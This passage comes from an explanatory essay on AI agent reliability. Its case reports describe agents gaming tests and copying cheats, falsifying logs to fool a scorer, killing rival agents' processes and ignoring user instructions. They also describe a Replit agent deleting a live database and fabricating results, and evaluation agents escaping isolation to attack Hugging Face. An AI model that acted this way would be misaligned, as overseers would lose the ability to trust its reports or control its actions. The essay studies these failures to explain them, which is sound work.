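A single agent can see the whole conversation. When it hands the job to another agent, it has to summarize what it knows, and it may leave out something the next agent needs. Suppose a mother tells the booking agent that she will accept any flight on Tuesday, provided her son's wheelchair can travel with them. The agent passes on "family of four, flexible on Tuesday", and the next agent books a small aircraft that can't carry the wheelchair. The booking is wrong even though the first agent's summary was true and the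 second agent followed its instructions.

The compounding formula also applies to handoffs. If each handoff preserves a condition like this 95% of the time, the condition survives five handoffs only about 77% of the time.

Ordinary programs also fail this way. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because a program on the ground supplied thruster data in English units to software that needed metric ones. The numbers carried no units, and the mismatch sent the spacecraft too low into the Martian atmosphere. Language models, unlike these programs, can ask what a message means, but failing to ask accounts for 6.8% of the failures in the MAST table.

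Later agents may also rely too heavily on earlier work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting task in which agents worked in sequence. The later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Each step made the forecast look better supported than it was.

Putting agents in a group discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents decisively favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and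 groups using other Claude models only 17% to 36%. The groups using other models did worse than chance because discussion tended to settle on what everybody already knew.

### Who authorised it?

Agents in a long chain of delegation can lose track of who approved what, as well as other information. Suppose a customer tells the booking agent that a manager has promised a $500 refund. The agent asks a second agent to arrange "the promised refund", and the second agent tells a third to "pay the approved $500". The third agent has permission to pay refunds and a clear instruction from another agent, but it cannot tell that the approval began as a customer's unsupported claim. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, but nobody with the authority to approve the refund has done so.

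The problem gets harder when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the failures in MAST, which Cemri and colleagues based on agents that share a workspace, with those among agents that have separate owners and private information. Some of the latter have no counterpart in MAST. Others do but have a different meaning, because an act can be faithful to one owner and a failure for another. When the airline's agent negotiates with a hotel's agent over rooms for stranded passengers, keeping quiet about the airline's budget is part of its job.

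Agents given conflicting orders can start to sabotage each other. Anthropic put three copies of the same model on a network and told each to convert the same Python program into a different language. At first, none of them had information about the others. The agents soon treated the interference as deliberate. They wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes, disabled each other's accounts, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Each of the three assignments was reasonable, but there was no rule that only one agent at a time may convert the program, and no agent had the job of enforcing one.

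In some runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers gave up. The outcome was peaceful, but the agents had agreed among themselves to abandon instructions from their users, and the winner had looked for a test that would favour its own language.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests had the wrong expected answer, so no correct program could pass them all. Its instructions forbade treating the test's inputs as special cases and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the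 test expected.

In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Sometimes the record held the work of live teammates, and sometimes Vaid planted an earlier agent's cheat in it. The figures below come from several experiments with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
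|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

Even in teams that began with an empty record, with no cheat planted in it, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a one-sentence statement in the instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone who received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but did not receive the sentence.

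Two explanations fit these results. An agent may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label made so much difference. A cheat also shows the agent a method that works, whatever its label, which would explain why many agents copied cheats labelled as rejected. Both could be true, and in either case an automatic check that mistakenly accepted one cheat led to many more.

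Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' previous code, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters reached only 12%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record listed it as accepted before the warning.

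There is also evidence that the spread of cheating has limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so here an incomplete handoff reduced cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

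These agents broke an explicit rule, so it would be an exaggeration to say that each of them worked. But a company that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have measured a 7% cheating rate, and could then have put it, under the same rule, into a team where nearly every agent cheated. It is unknown how often this happens outside programming problems with a deliberately broken test.

### Whether better agents will solve the problem

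Many of these teams were made up of models with little or no training in working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that multi-agent systems often amount to elaborate prompts, and predicts that this will change. If it does, the failures seen in 2025 may be a poor guide to how future teams will perform.

Good evidence supports this view. In Anthropic's conflict over the Python program, 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos 5 was also far better at pooling private facts. In another test, teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Older models proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Newer models merged most of theirs.

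But progress has been uneven. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its work. The more capable Mythos models often locked their rivals out before settling the conflict, and a locked-out agent may have been in the middle of important work. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't follow automatically from intelligence or from training each agent to behave well on its own.

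Some failures also depend very little on how well agents understand each other. Anthropic asked agents to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent tried to get its own work through by repeating its requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Identical models make this worse because they tend to choose the same tactic at the same time, but people do much the same when they rush to withdraw money from a failing bank, each with good reason.

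Better models should therefore prevent many of the misunderstandings, such as the lost wheelchair, but fewer of the failures that come from timing and shared resources. Amazon's outage involved no misunderstanding. A more capable agent in the slow Enactor's place could have checked again just before it wrote the plan, which would have made the race much less likely, but another agent could still have changed the plan between that check and the write. To rule that out, the system that stores the plans has to treat the check and the write as a single operation that no other process can interrupt.

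## Behaviour that the specification did not foresee

After Amazon's engineers traced the race condition, the rule the software had broken was easy to state: never delete the plan in use. In other cases, the hard part is working out what the rule should have been. Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, checking that the specification describes what people want.

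A booking agent can follow its instructions exactly and still do something the airline did not intend. Suppose its instructions tell it to refund the full fare in cash, and a customer paid for a $400 ticket with $300 in cash and a $100 voucher. The agent will refund $400 in cash, including $100 for the voucher, and every test that the airline writes from those instructions will mark the refund as correct.

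Let $e$ be the share of requests on which the agent departs from its specification, and $u$ the share on which it follows the specification but the airline doesn't want the result. The failure rate is then $e + u$. If each is one in 1,000 and the agent handles 1,000 requests a day, it fails on average twice a day. Cutting $e$ tenfold reduces that only to 1.1 failures a day. Tests drawn from the specification would show the success rate rising from 99.9% to 99.99%, while the true rate would rise from 99.8% to 99.89%.

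### Why autonomy widens the gap

A clerk who uses ordinary refund software knows many requirements that nobody wrote into the specification. When a $400 refund is wrong, for example, the clerk notices and asks a supervisor. An airline that replaces the clerk with a software agent has to supply that knowledge some other way, and it probably doesn't know everything the clerk knew.

Specifying correct behaviour is harder in an open environment. The million-move experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a couple of rules, so the right move could be specified for every position. On a street or in an airline's chat window, people can do anything that occurs to them, and whoever writes the specification has to guess most of it in advance.

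Agents also have more ways to complete a task than ordinary programs do. An ordinary refund program can use only the methods its programmers gave it, so nobody needs to forbid it from guessing a manager's password. An agent that can write and run code might try this, so its specification has to rule out methods as well as describe results. Employers rarely write lists of forbidden methods for people. As Hochstein points out, we know how to reason about the behaviour of the people we work with, and an employee who behaved unpredictably wouldn't keep the job for long.

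### Components that nobody specified line by line

In ordinary code, a reviewer can take the requirement "never refund more than the card payment", find the lines that enforce it and check them. A learned component has no such lines, because developers make it by running it on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well. A large language model has billions of these numbers. Developers use learning when they can't write the rule themselves. For example, nobody has a list of conditions on laser reflections that identifies every person on a road, including someone pushing a bicycle.

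The examples and the scoring method take the place of much of the specification. Either can differ from what the developers want even though nothing in it looks wrong. If no example shows a person pushing a bicycle at night, a reviewer would have to notice that this case is missing from perhaps millions of images.

Developers can still write requirements for the whole system, such as braking for anybody in the road, and test the car against them. But these tests only sample the car's behaviour, so they can't show that the rule holds for every input, as a reviewer sometimes can by reading a few lines of code.

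### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

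The car's sensors reported no faults. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its classification kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
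| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Two design decisions explain most of the table. First, Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Second, whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it couldn't detect that the woman was moving sideways, so it treated her as stationary until it had a little new history, and then predicted that she would follow the lane as a vehicle or bicycle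 would.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such emergencies, because a false alarm might make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After that second, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash. Uber hadn't designed the system to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The NTSB writes that the system withheld emergency braking "in accordance with its design". The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

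Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the carmaker's system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

At least two requirements were missing. The software needed to expect people to cross anywhere, and to remember an object's movements even when its label changed. As the NTSB describes them, the relevant rules governed what the software did with a classification. They were not hidden inside a learned component, so an engineer could have read them and objected.

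More driving would probably not have exposed the gaps in Uber's software. Its cars had already travelled that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, although the NTSB's analysis uses the word "occasionally". Uber even trained its operators to handle jaywalkers, using motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians on a closed course, but it hadn't prepared its software for them. Another trip would have been informative only if someone had compared the software's predictions with where people actually walked. A few runs on the closed course, with the software driving and a dummy pushing a bicycle, would have been a better test.

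The software's behaviour was an error, and the fix was fairly direct once Uber knew about it. Uber changed the software to account for jaywalking, keep each object's history and brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber knew that its software was unfinished and relied on a person to make up for it, so its specification implicitly required that person to keep watching during hours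 in which almost nothing happened.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit's agent writes and runs software for customers. According to AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, in July 2025 it reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, despite repeated instructions to make no changes. It also reportedly fabricated test results and data. The customer, Jason Lemkin, posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had disregarded an instruction to show every proposed change first, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

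The instructions covered the case, so the missing requirement was in the platform around the agent. An agent developing a program shouldn't be able to alter the database that real users depend on. The freeze seems to have been only a request in a conversation, with no technical enforcement. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases to prevent such deletions "categorically". Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) adds that Replit was building a planning-only mode that lets customers work with the agent without risking live code.

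Testing the agent's obedience might easily have missed the problem. If an agent breaks a freeze once in 10,000 actions, a trial of 100 actions has a 99% chance of showing no violation. Testing the platform would have been much easier, because an engineer could have ordered a deletion on a spare copy of the system and seen that nothing blocked it.

It isn't clear whether the agent made a mistake or was pursuing the wrong aim. Deleting the data served no obvious purpose, which suggests a mistake. The fabricated test results look more like an attempt to appear successful. The agent's explanation, that it "panicked instead of thinking", isn't reliable evidence either way, because a language model can produce a plausible story about its behaviour whether or not the story is true. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he then recovered it by hand.

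### OpenAI's evaluation of July 2026

A year later, OpenAI switched off some safeguards to test how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target program by exploiting one particular weakness. The instructions warned that an agent would fail if it used any other method, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But the test's creators estimate that they accidentally made 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't let anyone in.

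OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the assignment.

METR's investigators studied the agents' written reasoning to find out why. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. But they concluded from a published paper about the test that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to deceive it, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

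The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the task and then carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent, however, refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

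A rule against attacking other companies would have added little to what these agents had already written themselves. The evaluation seems to have lacked an acceptable way to end an impossible task. The booking agent can hand a hopeless case to an employee, but METR mentions no similar option in its account of these agents, which apparently had to choose between failing and cheating.

The incident happened during a test, and earlier runs had given warnings. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent couldn't complete a training task because it had no access to the files it needed, and it tried to get around the network restrictions. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders linked a security alert to an earlier run of the same evaluation, and the staff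 on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI paused evaluations in early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, but resumed them on 7 July after fixing the weakness it had found. It acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. More tests would have produced more warnings, but OpenAI also needed to treat the warnings as evidence about what its agents were trying to do.

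The agents were wrong about the scorer, but most of their behaviour was a skilful attempt to get a passing score. OpenAI wanted to measure whether they could do the task as set, and it calls their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation.

METR's findings about motives are less certain than its account of events. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part, for most of the reading. They couldn't question the other, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI chose which dates they investigated and could redact non-public information, though METR stands by its conclusions.

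### Why the failure count hides the difference

A blunder and a successful pursuit of the wrong aim count the same in a reliability figure. Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance as the share of tasks in which an agent breaks none of a list of constraints, whatever its reason for breaking one. Their study does not examine whether a system has the right values. Counting both kinds of failure the same way is sensible for adding up losses, since a mistaken $400 refund costs the airline $400 either way, but it can be badly misleading for predicting the next month's losses.

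Suppose two booking agents each overpay on one request in 1,000. The first misreads a rare fare class. The second was trained with a scoring system that rewarded closed complaints, and it overpays every customer who threatens to complain, normally one in 1,000. If one customer in 20 threatens to complain during a strike, the second agent will overpay on one request in 20.

| | Aim of the agent | Overpayments a day, normal month | Overpayments a day, strike |
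|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Pay the correct refund | 1 | 1 |
| Second agent | Close the complaint | 1 | 50 |

Both agents scored 99.9% before the strike. The airline could improve the first agent with a model that reads fares better, or with a vote among several copies if their misreadings are independent. To improve the second agent, it would have to change what the scoring system rewards. A vote would do little because the copies would have the same aim and choose the same generous refund, and a more capable model might only become better at spotting customers who are about to complain.

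An agent with the wrong aim may also falsify the evidence from which the airline calculates reliability. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked part of the record of their own commands. These cases were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer and very rarely about deceiving people. But any success rate that depends on such records could be too high, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

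Developers need to know why an agent misbehaved to choose the right remedy. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that AI companies log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones. The investigations would aim to find out what motivated the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. METR's own investigation of the July attack could answer only part of this, because its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

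### Would clearer instructions be enough?

A more complete specification would sometimes prevent these failures. Uber's software needed a provision for jaywalkers, and the booking agent needs a rule for vouchers. In both cases, developers could fix most of the problem by giving the system the missing rule, but somebody has to think of the case first.

Clearer wording helps much less when an agent already has the rule and breaks it. "Make no changes" is hard to misread, and Lemkin reportedly repeated it. OpenAI's agents discussed the restriction on methods at length while they looked for ways around it. The restriction may even have made matters worse. If the agents had not expected a scorer to enforce it, they might have submitted the answers they had worked out in the first few hours. That would have spoiled the test, but the agents would have had less reason to attack anyone.

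A better instruction would tell an agent to stop and explain when it can't finish. Vaid's agents had this instruction too, but whether they followed it depended largely on the model and on what their teammates had done.

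## Whether more capable models make more reliable systems

In Vaid's experiments, gpt-5.6-luna usually copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The choice of model matters, so an airline might wait for a better model instead of worrying about votes, handoffs and missing rules.

### The argument for waiting

The optimistic argument is that many of an agent's failures begin with a mistake by the model, and a more capable model makes fewer mistakes. A system built around it therefore fails less often if nothing else changes. The gain compounds over long tasks, and METR's time horizons have grown quickly.

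The model doesn't cause every failure, though, and even a perfect one would not fix the booking agent's double refund.

A bigger problem is that people give stronger models harder work and less supervision. If the booking agent makes ten errors a day and a clerk catches nine of them, one reaches customers. If a new model halves the errors and the airline moves the clerk to another job, five a day will reach customers. The fault lies in how the airline used the model, since it could have kept the clerk. But a company that pays for a more capable model usually wants more work out of it.

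An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks a system fails on. If a booking agent fails at random, raising its average would not make its failures predictable, as they would be if it failed only on multi-city trips.

### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure what the average leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the 26 airline tasks that remained after the check for errors.

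Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers then changed the conditions. They reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered details such as date formats and field names. From the results they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
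| | Kinds of action | Whether the agent uses the same mix of actions each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and computation stay similar |
| Robustness | Tool faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives a change of data format |
| | Wording | How much survives a rewording of the request |
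| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

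*Outcome consistency* depends on the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, $\hat p$. The variance of pass-or-fail results is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is never more than a quarter. The score is one minus the variance as a fraction of that maximum:

$$1 - 4\hat p(1-\hat p) = (2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs of a task scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ on that task, while three successes would give it 0.04. It scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Its final score is the average over all tasks.

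An earlier version of the study mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers spotted the error, according to the Princeton research group's online dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The corrected score is still slightly too high, because five runs can never split evenly. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of zero.

Benchmarks also differ in how they count repeated attempts. One common figure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries. Another, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

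$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

For an agent with an 80% success rate and five tries, the first is 99.97% and the second is 33%. A programmer who can run five versions of some code and keep the one that works cares about pass@k. An airline whose agent pays refunds cares about pass^k, since it can't ask customers to ignore the attempts that went wrong. For the two booking agents, the figures come out as follows:

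| | Fails on every multi-city trip | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five | 90% | 99.999% |
| Five successes in five | 90% | 59% |
| Average outcome consistency over five runs | 1 | 0.71 |

So pass@k makes the second agent look better, although the airline would find it much harder to use.

### Confidence and failure

An unpredictable agent would do less damage if it could tell when it had probably failed. After each agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked it how confident it was that it had succeeded.

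An agent has good *calibration* if it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so random scores would give about 0.5. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them has perfect calibration, but its scores don't distinguish its successes from its failures.

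The airline needs discrimination if it wants to send doubtful cases to its staff. Suppose the booking agent fails on ten requests in 1,000, and employees take over the 100 with the lowest confidence. If confidence is unrelated to failure, they will prevent about one of the ten. With excellent discrimination, they could prevent all ten for the same amount of work. Boris Tane's plan for repair agents that call a person only for problems they can't solve depends on the same ability.

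### What improved and what barely did

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, and rule violations became rarer. But outcome consistency stayed modest. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured, which may make consistent behaviour easier.

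Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but to take them in different orders. Most handled broken tools well, yet some lost accuracy when the researchers merely reworded a request. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that did not, though their reliability rose more slowly than their accuracy. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can find more ways to do a task.

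The dashboard's scores for individual agents allow a rough comparison between strong and weak ones. These are averages for the five least accurate and the five most accurate of the 15:

| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Tasks without a violation | 85% | 97% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.83 | 0.83 |
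| Same order of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The most accurate agent, at 80%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for picking out its failures.

The outcome consistency scores are harder to interpret because an agent that fails every time counts as consistent. The least accurate agent succeeded on 17% of tasks but scored 0.80, while the five agents in the middle, with an average accuracy of 56%, scored 0.67. Some of the apparent consistency of small models may therefore be consistent failure. For an airline choosing a model, pass^k is probably more useful because it counts only repeated success.

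### Would near-perfect models settle the matter?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would make separate measures of reliability unnecessary, because a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

The formula for consistency shows how close to perfect a model would have to be. If an agent's average success rate is $a$, its average outcome consistency is at least $(2a-1)^2$, ignoring noise from a small number of runs. At 80% accuracy that minimum is only 0.36, so accuracy alone reveals little about consistency, but at 99% it rises to 0.96. The optimist is therefore right that very high accuracy makes outcomes consistent.

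Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily improve discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day and succeeds at 99.9% of them could still be as confident about the one it fails as about the other 999. High accuracy on a benchmark also might not carry over to customers who phrase things differently.

### How far to trust the measurements

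Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, which cover only a small part of what agents do, and tested each with a single coordinating program. They relied on a language model to judge violations and did not study deliberate attacks. They also turned off the models' built-in randomness where possible, which may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in practice. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one shifts accuracy by almost four percentage points. Pan and colleagues warn more generally that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

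Faulty answer keys can also make an agent look overconfident when it is right. Calibration improved markedly once the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks, but consistency did not reliably improve.

GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. The answer to each task was in a file they could access, and in many cases an agent went directly to a copy of the benchmark online. The team fixed these leaks for the final version.

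The results may already be out of date, because in late November 2026 the dashboard had no results for newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The newest models it covered were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

### Random errors and consistent ones

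Even if stronger models fail less, the airline needs to know whether their remaining failures will be random or consistent, since voting helps only with the random kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, divided models' errors into those two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the part of the error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *incoherence*. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, its average squared error is $1-p$, of which $(1-p)^2$ is bias and $p(1-p)$ is variance. Its incoherence on that task is therefore $p$. The booking agent that fails on every multi-city trip has an incoherence of zero, while the one that fails on a random tenth of requests has an incoherence of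 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, general-knowledge questions and software repairs, and the models generally attempted each one at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance.

Models usually reason longer on harder tasks, so difficulty could have explained the result. The researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning or more actions than the median were more incoherent but about as accurate as the others. So length seems to be associated with randomness even when difficulty stays the same.

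Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, researchers trained small models to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

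A larger model can be more incoherent without being less reliable. An agent that improves from 50% to 90% on a task fails only a fifth as often, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Higher incoherence can even help, because voting can then fix a larger share of the remaining errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. The airline can similarly compare several answers about a proposed refund before paying it, but it can't rerun an afternoon of real cancellations and average the results.

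Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion may be too broad for agents at work, because all the models in the study are now old and the tasks used to measure bias had clear right answers. The researchers believe the training goals for these tasks were essentially correct. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting errors will come to dominate as more capable models eliminate other kinds. The attack on Hugging Face fits that worry better than it fits a random accident, since about 700 agents joined it, most for the same reason.

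### The model that OpenAI held back

After that attack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model that followed, never did. This is good evidence for the optimists, though it comes from one test that OpenAI designed and ran on its own models.

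On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed from its predecessor in both respects and wasn't reliable enough to release safely. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model didn't check back for further directions.

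Both regressions would make an agent harder to supervise. If the booking agent stops asking before it makes an unusual payment and then misreports what it paid, the airline loses two chances to catch a mistake. A higher rate of finished tasks could easily hide these regressions.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the setback delayed its releases by weeks. The episode is still a clear counterexample to the idea that every gain in capability also improves reliability. It also shows that a developer can notice the difference before release if it tests for these behaviours and is willing to act on the results.

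### Which parts have followed capability

Success rates and calibration have clearly improved with capability. Rule violations have mostly fallen, but GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason not to assume that they always will. Capability is much less closely linked to doing a job the same way twice or telling successes from failures, at least in the models researchers have measured.

Rabanser and colleagues suspect the reason is that companies deliberately trained their models for calibration and safety, though they can't confirm this because the training methods are secret. If they are right, consistency and discrimination could improve quickly once developers train for them too. But improvements from training can also disappear in the next version. An airline that replaces its agent's model would therefore need to repeat its tests, running each request several times, even if the new model scores higher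 on every benchmark.

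## Why testing cannot demonstrate very high reliability

Each time an airline tests a new model, the number of requests it must run grows in proportion to the reliability it wants to show. Testing takes days for errors in ordinary refunds but decades for passport leaks, because the airline has to show that leaks are much rarer.

### The rule of three

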